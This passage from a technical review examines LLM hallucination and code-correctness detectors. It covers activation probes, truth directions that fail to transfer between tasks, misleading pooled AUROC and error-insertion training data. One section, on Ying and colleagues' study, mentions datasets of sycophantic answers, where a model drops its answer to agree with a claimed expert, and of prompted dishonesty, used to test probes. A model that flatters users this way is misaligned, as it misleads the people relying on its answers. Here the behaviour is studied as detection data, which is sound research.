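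The advantage didn't extend to gpt-oss's verdicts or to program correctness for either model. At some layers of gpt-oss, copying produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, yet the value probe scored only 0.52 to 0.58 on new languages, no better than it did with random directions. Directions that control the verdict do so whether it is right or wrong, so finding them doesn't guarantee a way to tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

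### Why a pooled AUROC can mislead

All of these AUROCs are pooled, which means they compare programs written for different problems as well as programs for the same one. Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of two problems, and nine pass for the easy problem but only one passes for the hard one. A detector gives every program for the hard problem a risk score of 0.8 and every program for the easy one 0.2.

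There are ten faulty programs and ten correct ones, so there are 100 pairs to compare:

| Faulty program from | Correct program from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 81 | 81 |
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 1 | 0 |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 9 (tied) | 4.5 |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 (tied) | 4.5 |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100, or 0.90, but the AUROC within each problem is 0.50 because the detector can't distinguish between programs for the same problem. With more problems, pairs from the same problem make up an even smaller share of all pairs. In a test set of 200 problems with ten programs each, that share is at most 0.5%.

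Campos and colleagues calculated AUROC both pooled across problems and within problems. For program correctness under a change of language, pooled AUROC was 0.67 to 0.81, but within-problem AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.64 for every method and both models. For Qwen3-Coder, plain confidence had the highest within-problem AUROC, 0.629.

They also trained a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. The table compares this probe with the one on the judging step, each tested on the language it was trained on.

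| Probe | Qwen3-Coder, pooled | Qwen3-Coder, within problems | gpt-oss, pooled | gpt-oss, within problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| When judging the finished program | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that has never seen the program matches one that has. It must be predicting which problems the model will fail on. The judging probe for gpt-oss does distinguish programs for the same problem, but its score within problems fell to 0.609 on new languages. (The prompt-only probe should score exactly 0.5 within problems, since all ten programs share a prompt. Small numerical differences between runs presumably explain the deviations.)

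A detector of this kind can still help decide which problems need tests or a human reviewer, but it is nearly useless for choosing among ten programs for the same problem. The earlier AUROCs for code from Li and colleagues and Bouchard and colleagues, including those for functional entropy, don't measure how well a detector makes that choice, because both groups scored only one program per problem.

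CodeTD's ratings can help pick a correct program from several candidates. When Voronkova and colleagues picked the highest-rated of 25 programs for each HumanEval problem, 56.7% of the picks were correct for DeepSeek-Coder, compared with 39.1% for a random choice. For Magicoder, a stronger model on this benchmark, the share rose only from 72.5% to 74.3%. The researchers didn't repeat this test after moving the detector to another benchmark.

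If detectors mostly predict which problems a model can solve, agreement between samples might predict the same thing without any labels. Campos and colleagues tested this by using EigenScore to predict whether at least half of a problem's programs would pass. For Qwen3-Coder, EigenScore was close to chance on LiveCodeBench (0.504) but reached 0.658 on BigCodeBench. For gpt-oss, it reached 0.660 on LiveCodeBench but only 0.518 on BigCodeBench. Averaging the model's confidence over the same programs was never significantly worse than EigenScore, and it reached 0.877 for Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench. This result doesn't count against functional entropy, because EigenScore compares activations rather than what the programs do.

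### Which activations to read

The designer of a probe has to choose which layer and token it reads. Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) trained probes on MBPP, tested them on HumanEval, and found that the best choice differs between models (*Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*). The last token of the whole response worked best for DeepSeek-Coder and Magicoder, but the last token of the code worked best for Code Llama. Later layers worked better for Magicoder, while the layer made little difference for DeepSeek-Coder.

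Their detector, AutoProbe, makes the choice automatically. It collects activations from several layers at four positions (the first and last tokens of the response and of the code), learns a weight for each, and passes the weighted combination to a classifier. Vu and colleagues report improvements of up to 18% over an earlier probe for detecting insecure code, and of up to 111% over other methods for functional correctness as programs become more complex. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because "up to" describes the most favourable case and, on a measure that can't exceed 1, a 111% improvement is possible only over a method that scored below 0.48.

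The best choice also depends on the benchmark. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) showed this in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, using four models of seven to eight billion parameters. They looked for a direction in the activations that separates correct programs from faulty ones, and used it to pick the correct program out of four for the same problem, so the problem's difficulty can't inflate the result. Guessing is right 25% of the time.

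Across 576 configurations, subtracting the average activations of faulty programs from those of correct ones generally beat principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation and is also the basis of LAT. No other design choice was consistently better. Averaging activations over all the program's tokens worked better on BigCodeBench (71% to 77% correct, compared with 48% to 54% for the last token, in one otherwise identical setup), but the last token worked better on HumanEval (65% to 75%, compared with 50% to 64%). AutoProbe learns its weights from training data, so they could be wrong for a different benchmark.

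The training data affected accuracy more on BigCodeBench than on HumanEval. Average accuracy on BigCodeBench was 52% with directions learned from BigCodeBench, 35% with directions from an extended version of MBPP, and 22% with directions from problems generated by a language model. On HumanEval, the corresponding figures were 50%, 43% and 42%.

### Programs that differ by a single fault

A correct and a faulty program usually differ in many ways unrelated to the fault, such as variable names or the choice of algorithm. Ribeiro and colleagues expected a cleaner signal without these differences, so they made small changes to correct programs, such as replacing `a + b` with `a - b`, and kept the versions that failed the tests.

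On BigCodeBench, a direction learned from these pairs distinguished new pairs of the same kind with 83.3% accuracy. But it picked the correct program from four ordinary candidates only 19.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A direction learned from ordinary failed attempts picked correctly 56.7% of the time. Choosing the layer using BigCodeBench's own candidates raised the first direction's accuracy from 19.6% to 32.9%, so a badly chosen layer explains only part of the gap. On HumanEval, the loss was much smaller, from 52.8% to 47.6%.

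The activations evidently contain information about whether someone has damaged a correct program, but detecting that damage is different from judging a program written from scratch. Real mistakes often come from a wrong approach, so there is no correct original to compare against.

In each ordinary pair, the correct program is the benchmark's reference solution and the faulty one comes from a language model, so the direction could also partly reflect who wrote the program. When Ribeiro and colleagues added faulty programs that a language model had rewritten, accuracy on BigCodeBench stayed at 19.0%, which is some evidence against this explanation. Taking the correct and faulty programs from the same model is a better control. Campos and colleagues did this, and the scores within problems were low.

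## Whether a truth signal learned on one task works on another

Probes for code lose much of their advantage when they are tested on a different code benchmark. Moving from factual questions to programs is a bigger change. Most tests of transfer between tasks leave out code, and researchers disagree about what the results mean.

### One truth direction or several

The linear probes in these tests have the same form as the one Obeso and colleagues trained to find invented names, except that p is now the probability that an output is correct:

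p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The product w·h measures how far the activations h lie along the direction of w, so researchers call w a truth direction. A detector can use 1 − p as its risk score.

A probe trained on trivia should also detect wrong sums and faulty programs if the model represents every kind of truth along the same direction. If each task has its own direction, every new task needs a new probe and new labels.

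*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) describes mixed early results. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell found in 2023 that a network trained with their method, SAPLMA, on true and false statements about several subjects could judge statements about another subject. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then showed that a simple linear probe was enough, and named the pattern the "geometry of truth". But Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that SAPLMA lost about 20% of its accuracy on negated statements. Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained probes on many different question datasets and found that the probes failed to generalize.

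### Seven datasets compared

Azizian and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B answer questions from seven datasets. Natural Questions (NQ), SimpleQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD cover general knowledge, and the models were given a supporting passage for the last two. BioASQ covers biology, SVAMP has simple arithmetic problems, and GSM8K has harder ones. A language model judged each answer against the reference. The researchers then trained a linear probe on the end-of-answer activations from each dataset and tested it on the other six.

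Probes transferred among TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, but not to or from BioASQ or the mathematics datasets. The results were similar for all three models and for the other layer and token position that the researchers tried.

To compare two probes, Azizian and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of their weights, w₁·w₂ / (|w₁||w₂|). The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, but the TriviaQA and NQ probes had one above 0.7. Pairs with a higher cosine tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59.

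The researchers conclude that the different directions cause the failures, but a correlation can't establish causation, and theirs accounts for only about 35% of the variation in transfer. They also calculated it from 42 combinations of the same seven datasets, which aren't independent observations.

"Orthogonal" is also a strong word for a cosine below 0.5, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so two tasks whose directions have a cosine of 0.3 would be far more similar than expected by chance.

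A further test used sparse probes, which are trained so that most of their weights are zero. Probes for TriviaQA and NQ shared more than 30% of the activations they used, while most other pairs shared less than 15%. Low overlap does not by itself show that two tasks have different truth signals. When several activations carry the same information, this kind of training tends to keep one and drop the others, so two probes can use different activations to detect the same signal.

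### An example with two activations

Suppose a model had only two activations, and its answers to four trivia questions and four arithmetic questions produced these values:

| Task | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | (2, 1) and (2, −1) | (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) |
| Arithmetic | (1, 2) and (−1, 2) | (1, −2) and (−1, −2) |

For trivia, the first number separates correct answers from wrong ones. A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 assigns p = 0.88 to correct answers and p = 0.12 to wrong ones, so its AUROC is 1.

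On arithmetic, the probe still uses only the first number, which is 1 for one correct answer and one wrong answer, and −1 for the other two, so its AUROC is 0.5. The activations still separate right from wrong just as clearly, but along the direction (0, 1), which is orthogonal to the probe.

A probe can also fail when its direction is right. Suppose the activations for biology answers follow the trivia pattern, but with 5 added to the first number, so that it is 7 for correct answers and 3 for wrong ones. The trivia probe still ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but it gives the wrong answers p = 0.95, so a user with a threshold of 0.5 would accept all the wrong answers too. Shifts like this are likely in practice. When Azizian and colleagues plotted the activations, most tasks formed separate clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small compared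 with the distance between tasks.

### Training on a mixture of tasks

A probe trained on both tasks in the example could learn w = (1, 1). It would give every correct answer a score (w·h) of 3 or 1 and every wrong answer −1 or −3, so its AUROC would be 1 on both tasks. So a single probe can work on two tasks that share no direction, but it wouldn't help with a third task that depended on a third activation.

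Azizian and colleagues' results are consistent with this. A probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than the seven specialized probes. Adding up the specialized probes' weights worked about as well. But when they trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh, accuracy dropped substantially.

They tried two ways to close this gap. The first used labels from the seventh dataset to find the best weighted sum of the other six directions, but this still did worse than a specialized probe. The second replaced the linear probe with 16 small networks and a component that chooses among them for each answer. On the seventh dataset, this did no better than a linear probe trained on the same other six datasets.

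Choosing a more cautious threshold also has a major drawback. Azizian and colleagues wanted to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on a new task. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from the scores of labelled examples held back from training, and a second version is designed for multiple tasks.

| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted, average |
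|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Version for multiple tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The version for multiple tasks usually keeps errors well below the limit, but it rejects about three-quarters of the correct answers.

### Shared and specific directions in the same model

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a shared direction may exist even when a signal fails to transfer, because training on one task may not find it. They propose that a model has some directions that work for every kind of truth, some for a few kinds, and some for only one.

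The main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B with true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. A probe trained on only one kind, whichever it was, also worked well on the other four, which is direct evidence of shared information.

The same probes almost entirely failed on two datasets of lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The first contains sycophantic answers, where the model abandons its answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. In the second, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violates the user's expectation and counts as the lie. A probe trained on this second dataset scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of statement. A score below 0.5 isn't surprising, because the training labels reversed true and false.

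A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, which Ying and colleagues take as confirmation that a general truth direction exists. But the probe could also be a sum of unrelated directions, like the probe (1, 1) in the earlier example, which worked on both tasks it was trained on. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility when they discuss why their general direction didn't improve the model's answers. Adding the general direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while adding most of the specific directions slightly increased it.

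The evidence for specific directions is more convincing. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated the process. They then removed directions shared by only some of the datasets. Probes trained on the remaining activations were still accurate for individual kinds of truth, but their accuracy on the other kinds was close to chance.

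Fine-tuning a model can also change how well a probe transfers. Probes trained on ordinary statements (all the kinds except ethics) scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers from the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, on answers from the chat versions. A probe that transfers well on one version of a model may therefore need retesting after an update.

### What a better similarity measure explains

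Ying and colleagues also argue that the plain cosine is a poor way to compare probes, because it ignores how much each activation varies. For example, two probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine of −0.98, so they look like opposites. But if the first activation has a variance of 1 and the second only 0.0001, the second barely affects either score, and the probes rank outputs in almost the same order.

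The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) √(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the test data. For these two probes it is (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01), or 0.98. Across Ying and colleagues' datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the plain cosine.

The result is less informative than it sounds because the Mahalanobis cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The probe trained on the test task is nearly perfect on that task, so any probe whose scores closely match its scores must also do well. Computing the measure also requires a probe for the new task, and the labels needed to train it could be used to test the old probe directly. The measure does show that low plain cosines, including those reported by Azizian and colleagues, are weak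 evidence that two tasks have nothing in common.

### Layers, difficulty and instructions

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied one condition at a time. They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on statements about cities and arithmetic equations. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

The choice of layer can reverse how a probe ranks true and false statements. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on new statements of that form from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its AUROC at layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, so it ranked almost every true statement below the false ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement. The early layers apparently represent whether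 a statement fits a familiar pattern before the model has processed the "not".

Probes also transferred less well to harder versions of a task. One set of statements gives the number of cities in a list that are in a certain country. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model can judge the shorter lists by checking two facts, without counting. Probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

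The researchers then put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, the probe directions with and without the question were almost orthogonal, as measured by plain cosine similarity. At layer 25, the question improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts. The average AUROC rose from 0.96 to 1.00 for probes trained on one-operation equations. Probes trained on two-operation equations had transferred weakly without the question but reached 0.96 with it. Adding the question didn't solve the problem of transfer to harder tasks.

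A comparison of probes can depend on the prompts as well as the tasks. If the prompts in one dataset include an instruction to judge a statement and those in another contain only the statement, a probe may fail to transfer because of the difference in wording.

### Written statements and the model's own answers

The studies also applied their probes to different kinds of text. Poulis and colleagues used statements written in advance, as did Ying and colleagues for the five ordinary kinds of truth. Azizian and colleagues used answers the model generated.

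A model given the statement "The city of Paris is in Germany" has probably learned the right country, so its activations can reflect the conflict. But when a model generates a wrong answer, it often hasn't learned the right one. The probe then has to rely on other signs, such as uncertainty or weak familiarity, which may differ more from task to task. Simhi and colleagues showed that models also make mistakes about facts they have learned, so this distinction isn't strict.

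Some of the results support this explanation. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on written one-operation equations scored 0.96 on written facts, about three-quarters of the way through the model. Azizian and colleagues tested the same model at about the same depth and found that mathematics was isolated from factual questions. But their mathematics datasets contain word problems instead of bare equations, so the two studies differ in more than the source of the text.

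Other results show that the explanation is incomplete. Probes failed on longer lists, harder equations and the dataset where the prompt asks for dishonesty, although all of these used written statements. Probes trained on a model's own answers, however, did transfer among the general-knowledge datasets.

The difference in data therefore probably explains part of the conflict, and the prompt and the work needed to judge an answer probably explain other parts. The biology result is still unexplained, because BioASQ tests factual knowledge but was as isolated as mathematics. None of the three studies tested the same questions both as written statements and as the model's own answers while keeping the model, layer and prompt fixed. Such a test would show how much the source of the text matters.

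### Probes that recognize the task

A probe can also fail because it never learned much about truth. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found an example in RAGTruth, a dataset that combines question answering, summarization, and writing prose from structured data. People labelled 86% of Llama-2-7B's responses to the structured-data task as hallucinations, compared with 52% for question answering and 46% for summarization.

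The researchers built a rule that, regardless of content, flags every response to the structured-data task and no others. On the full dataset, this rule nearly matches the published detectors, including ReDeEP, which estimates how much the model relies on the supplied text and how much on its stored knowledge.

| Detector | AUROC on all of RAGTruth |
|---|---|
| Flag every structured-data response | 0.712 |
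| SAPLMA | 0.704 |
| SEP | 0.714 |
| ReDeEP, two versions | 0.733 and 0.746 |

Within individual tasks, the first version of ReDeEP scored only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on structured data. The pooled score is misleading because a detector can raise it by telling the tasks apart, just as a detector for code can raise its score by separating hard programming problems from easy ones. A linear probe can easily do this, since Dubanowska and colleagues found that one could identify the structured-data task from the activations with an AUROC of 1.0.

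A linear probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.80 on RAGTruth but 0.51 on SQuAD. SAPLMA had the highest score when trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, at only 0.55. When the linear probe was trained on one of RAGTruth's three tasks and tested on another, it scored 0.45 to 0.56.

However, in this last comparison the probe scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task it was trained on, so its score had little room to fall on another task. The researchers had also chosen its layer using the combined dataset, which may have favoured a layer that identifies the task. Their results are good evidence that the combined score overstated what the detectors had learned, but weaker evidence that a strong truth signal fails to transfer.

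### Smaller losses between question datasets

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, tried to improve transfer by giving the probe less information that is specific to a dataset. A typical probe reads thousands of activations from one layer. Theirs reads a single number per layer, which measures how the layer changed the activations:

1. At each token, find which earlier tokens the layer's attention draws on most.
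2. Measure how strongly the layer's update to the activations points towards the activations of each of those tokens.
3. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two patterns. A low value suggests that the update mostly moves information from the text, and a high value that it adds knowledge stored in the model.
4. Average the values over all tokens and pass the results for all layers to a small neural network.

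The researchers trained this probe on each of four datasets (HaluEval, SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA) and tested it on the others. Its AUROC fell by 8.61% on average, compared with 10.18% for SAPLMA and 11.67% for SEP, and was never below 0.66.

The advantage over SAPLMA is small, and Zhang and colleagues give no margin of error for these averages. All four datasets contain questions, so the result doesn't show that the probe would work on a different kind of task. SAPLMA's score fell only modestly here, but it fell almost to the level of guessing when Dubanowska and colleagues moved it from RAGTruth to SQuAD, so the size of the drop evidently depends heavily on which datasets researchers compare.

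### From English to Arabic

In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) translated TruthfulQA into Arabic and had six models answer both versions. They trained a small neural network on how the activations and attention changed between layers for each answer, along with statistics about the token probabilities. The table gives AUROCs, with the training language first.

| Model | English to English | Arabic to English | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic |
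|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allam | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Silma | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Ministral | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Aya | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained on English and tested on Arabic, or the reverse, does about as well as one trained on the test language. Silma's detector does worse than guessing in both directions. Alansari and colleagues suggest that multilingual models represent different languages more similarly than models built mainly for Arabic do. But Aya is also multilingual, and its detector transfers well only from English to Arabic.

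These scores may be higher than a user would get in practice. Before testing on a new language, the researchers rescaled the features using the whole test set, though not its labels. This corrects for differences in the features' scale between the two languages, but someone checking a single answer has no test set to use for rescaling.

They also tested transfer to HalluScore, a different set of Arabic questions. For four of the six models, a detector trained on the Arabic version of TruthfulQA did better on HalluScore than one trained on HalluScore itself. Some of these gains were measured on very few correct answers. Judging from the published F1 scores, the 206 test answers included only 9 correct ones for Phi-4-mini, 12 for Aya and 16 for Silma, so scoring a few answers differently could change the AUROC considerably.

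### From factual questions to code

None of these transfer tests includes code. Li and colleagues evaluated detectors on both questions and code, but trained each supervised detector separately for each dataset.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) directly tested whether a signal learned on one task works on others. The researchers trained a model with 52 billion parameters to predict whether it could answer a question, before it wrote an answer. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and used the share of correct ones as the training target. They tested the predictor on other tasks, including requests for Python functions collected from GitHub. For comparison, they trained another version on TriviaQA, arithmetic, Python, and LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage. The training data for both versions excluded GSM8K.

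| Test task | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on all four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A predictor trained only on trivia had an AUROC of 0.687 on code, where guessing gives 0.5, so some of the signal transferred. A predictor whose training included code reached 0.881, so the trivia predictor kept about half of that advantage over guessing. Transfer improved with model size across the range tested. The trivia predictor's probabilities were less reliable than its rankings, and they were mostly too low on new tasks.

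The researchers retrained the whole model instead of fitting a probe to fixed activations, so this isn't a test of a linear truth direction. Because the predictor saw only the request, it could identify problems that the model was likely to fail but couldn't distinguish a correct program from a faulty one for the same problem. The model dates from 2022, and the study didn't test transfer from code to factual questions.

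A brief literature search found no newer study that trains a detector on factual questions and tests it on code, or the reverse. The search was too limited to rule one out.

Two newer studies show that it would be practical to train one probe on factual questions and another on code, using the same model, and test each on the other task, because both studies fit linear probes to activations from before the model answers. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), a probe trained on TriviaQA transferred to the other datasets better than the baseline methods did, except on GSM8K. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe reached an AUROC of 0.842 when predicting whether Qwen3-4B would solve programming problems, after the researchers removed the effect of prompt length. Prompt length alone reached 0.657.

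Results on mathematics suggest that a truth signal learned on facts would work much less well on code. Probes trained on simple facts transferred poorly to counting and multi-step arithmetic, and to judge a program, a model often has to work out step by step what the code does. However, the probes that Obeso and colleagues trained to find invented names and dates also predicted wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, although the length of the solutions may have helped.

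## Detectors trained on one task and detectors trained on many

Researchers also fine-tune language models to read a finished answer, along with the user's request and any supplied documents, and mark the parts that are wrong. Because these detectors use only text, they work on answers from closed models and need no web search or test run. But training one takes thousands of labelled examples, and few datasets mark exactly where real hallucinations occur.

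### Inserting errors into correct answers

Many researchers get around the shortage by starting with correct answers and inserting errors. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, did this in four steps:

1. Take a correct answer. For code, this is the fix that developers wrote for a problem in SWE-bench.
2. Prompt a language model to propose a small replacement. In `torch.cuda.set_device(gpu)`, for example, it might replace `set_device` with `set_active_device`, which doesn't exist.
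3. Reject the proposal if the original text occurs more than once, if the edit changes too much, or if the invented name already appears in the evidence.
4. Apply the replacement and label exactly the new characters as the hallucination.

About half of the attempted edits to code passed the checks, which also removed edits containing giveaway words such as "incorrect".

A detector trained on these examples may learn to recognize the insertion instead of the error. In the code examples, developers wrote the correct code and a language model, Gemma 4 31B, wrote the inserted errors, so a detector could score well by noticing where the writing style changes. The checks in step 3 don't remove this clue, but it would disappear when a coding assistant writes the whole program.

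Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, tried to remove such clues from three sets of conversations. A language model described the length, tone and other features of the genuine replies, and another model wrote false replies in the same style. The results were mixed. For detectors tested on a different set of conversations from the one they were trained on, style matching raised the average F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) from 0.824 to 0.867. But on false replies written by a different model, it lowered F1 from 0.867 to 0.846.

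Another test is to change the model that inserts the errors. In *HalluPeer* (2026), which covers reviews of scientific papers, detectors trained on errors inserted by Qwen3-32B did about as well on errors inserted by a Mistral model and a Llama model. The detectors therefore didn't depend heavily on Qwen's style, although all three models followed the same procedure and could have left similar patterns in the text.

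The researchers also tested a detector on 1,161 real reviews, in which annotators had found 20 hallucinations. It caught all 20 but had a false-positive rate of 22.1%, or about 250 false alarms, so about one flag in 14 would be correct. The result shows that training on inserted errors can help find real ones, but 20 cases are too few to measure the detection rate precisely.

### One detector for documents and code

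Kovács and colleagues created 74,285 examples from code, the output of developers' commands, research papers, software README files and Wikipedia, and inserted errors into half of them. They added two existing datasets, RAGTruth and PsiloQA, which has questions about Wikipedia articles in 14 languages.

The researchers count any part of an answer as a hallucination if the request and the evidence don't support it. For code, this includes wrong logic, behaviour nobody asked for, and invented functions or arguments. The evidence is the project's code before the fix. Because the files are often too long to include in full, the researchers added definitions of the functions each answer uses and documentation for outside libraries. Otherwise, a correct call to a function outside the excerpt would look invented.

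Their main detector, LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, has two billion parameters and outputs the passages it classifies as unsupported. They score it mainly by span F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged characters that are inside a labelled error) and recall (the share of labelled characters that the detector flags). For example, if a detector flags all 33 characters of `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)` but only the 17 characters of `set_active_device` are labelled, precision is 17/33, or 0.52, recall is 1, and span F1 is 0.68.

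The table gives results on 2,015 code answers from projects that were not in the training data. The last column is the F1 for whole answers, where an answer counts as flagged if the detector marks any part of it.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Span F1 | Whole-answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-large, trained on documents | 0.112 | 0.373 | 0.172 | 0.684 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, general prompt | 0.108 | 0.665 | 0.186 | 0.655 |
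| Nemotron-3-Ultra, prompt about the task | 0.132 | 0.589 | 0.216 | 0.700 |
| LettuceDetect-mmBERT, trained on the mixture | 0.619 | 0.430 | 0.508 | 0.770 |
| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, trained on the mixture | 0.596 | 0.609 | 0.602 | 0.835 |

The whole-answer scores of the first three detectors are worse than they look. Since 50.3% of the answers contain an error, flagging every answer would give a precision of 0.503, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. MiniCheck, which was designed to check claims against documents, has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.00, so it must be flagging nearly every answer. Three other detectors that judge whole answers have precisions of 0.50 to 0.53, hardly better than chance.

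Despite its 550 billion parameters, the general-purpose model Nemotron-3-Ultra often marked correct new code as unsupported because the code wasn't in the project. A statement missing from the source is suspicious in a summary, but a bug fix has to contain something new, so the detector must judge whether the new code follows from the request. A prompt explaining the task raised Nemotron's span F1 by only 0.03.

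### How much of the gain comes from matching data

The span F1 of 0.602 is 0.43 higher than that of the detector trained on documents. Most of the gain probably comes from the training data rather than from a larger model, because LettuceDetect-mmBERT has fewer parameters than LettuceDetect-large (307 million compared with 396 million) and still reaches 0.508.

But the training and test answers were produced by the same procedure, in which the same model made small edits and the same rules set where a labelled passage begins and ends. A detector trained on these data learns those conventions as well as how to check code, whereas a prompted judge was not trained on them.

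Comparing the trained detector with a prompted model on documents, which general-purpose models handle better, gives a rough estimate of the effect. The table lists span F1 for gpt-oss-120b with a general prompt.

| Source | gpt-oss-120b | LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 0.602 | 0.749 | 0.147 |
| Wikipedia | 0.658 | 0.817 | 0.159 |
| README files | 0.666 | 0.866 | 0.200 |
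| Command output | 0.331 | 0.719 | 0.388 |
| Code | 0.177 | 0.602 | 0.425 |

Training adds 0.15 to 0.20 on the three document sources. If most of that comes from learning the conventions, a similar share of the gain on code may come from the same thing, and the remaining 0.2 or so would come from getting better at the task itself. This estimate is tentative because signs of insertion may be easier to spot in code than in prose.

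RAGTruth contains errors that models made on their own and people then marked. Although the detector's training data included RAGTruth examples, its whole-answer F1 is 0.818 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.974 on Wikipedia and 0.984 on README files. RAGTruth's smaller share of hallucinated answers (35%) explains some of the difference, but the inserted errors also seem easier to find.

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend training or tuning a detector on one dataset and testing it on another. Kovács and colleagues didn't train a version without the code examples or a version on code alone. Their results therefore don't show whether training on the documents helped with code, or how the mixed detector would do on a task it wasn't trained on.

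Span F1 is also sensitive to disagreements about where an error starts and ends. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) took 154 answers in which several people had marked the errors and scored each person against the majority of the others. The average F1 was 0.653 when they counted shared characters and 0.288 when the boundaries had to match exactly. A span F1 of about 0.6 is therefore not necessarily poor. However, Kovács and colleagues' labels follow one consistent rule, so a detector could in principle score much higher on them.

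### From mathematics to code

In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on mistakes from a model's own solutions instead of inserted errors. They collected GPT-4o-mini's solutions to mathematics problems and had four other models mark the mistakes. A weighted average of the marks gave each token a label between 0 and 1, and they trained Qwen3-8B to predict these labels. They then tested it, without further training, on code in which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had labelled the mistakes.

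The results use two metrics, both from 0 to 100. The error score is the token-level F1 on responses that contain labelled mistakes. The clean score is the percentage of tokens in error-free responses that the detector does not flag. A detector that flags nothing has an error score of 0 and a clean score of 100. The table gives the error score and then the clean score for responses by GPT-4o-mini. CodeElo and LiveCodeBench-Lite contain programming contest problems.

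| Training | Math-500 | CodeElo | LiveCodeBench-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 64.55, 98.71 | 49.37, 98.95 | 41.30, 98.70 |
| Mathematics and code | 64.56, 98.63 | 73.61, 95.14 | 70.16, 93.55 |
| Separate detectors, weights averaged | 48.75, 93.53 | 68.00, 91.29 | 63.53, 87.74 |

The error scores are more informative than the clean scores, because a detector can get a high clean score by missing most mistakes. The clean scores of about 99 in the first row are therefore not evidence that the detector transferred to code. Adding code to the training data raised the error scores by 24 and 29 points without reducing performance on mathematics.

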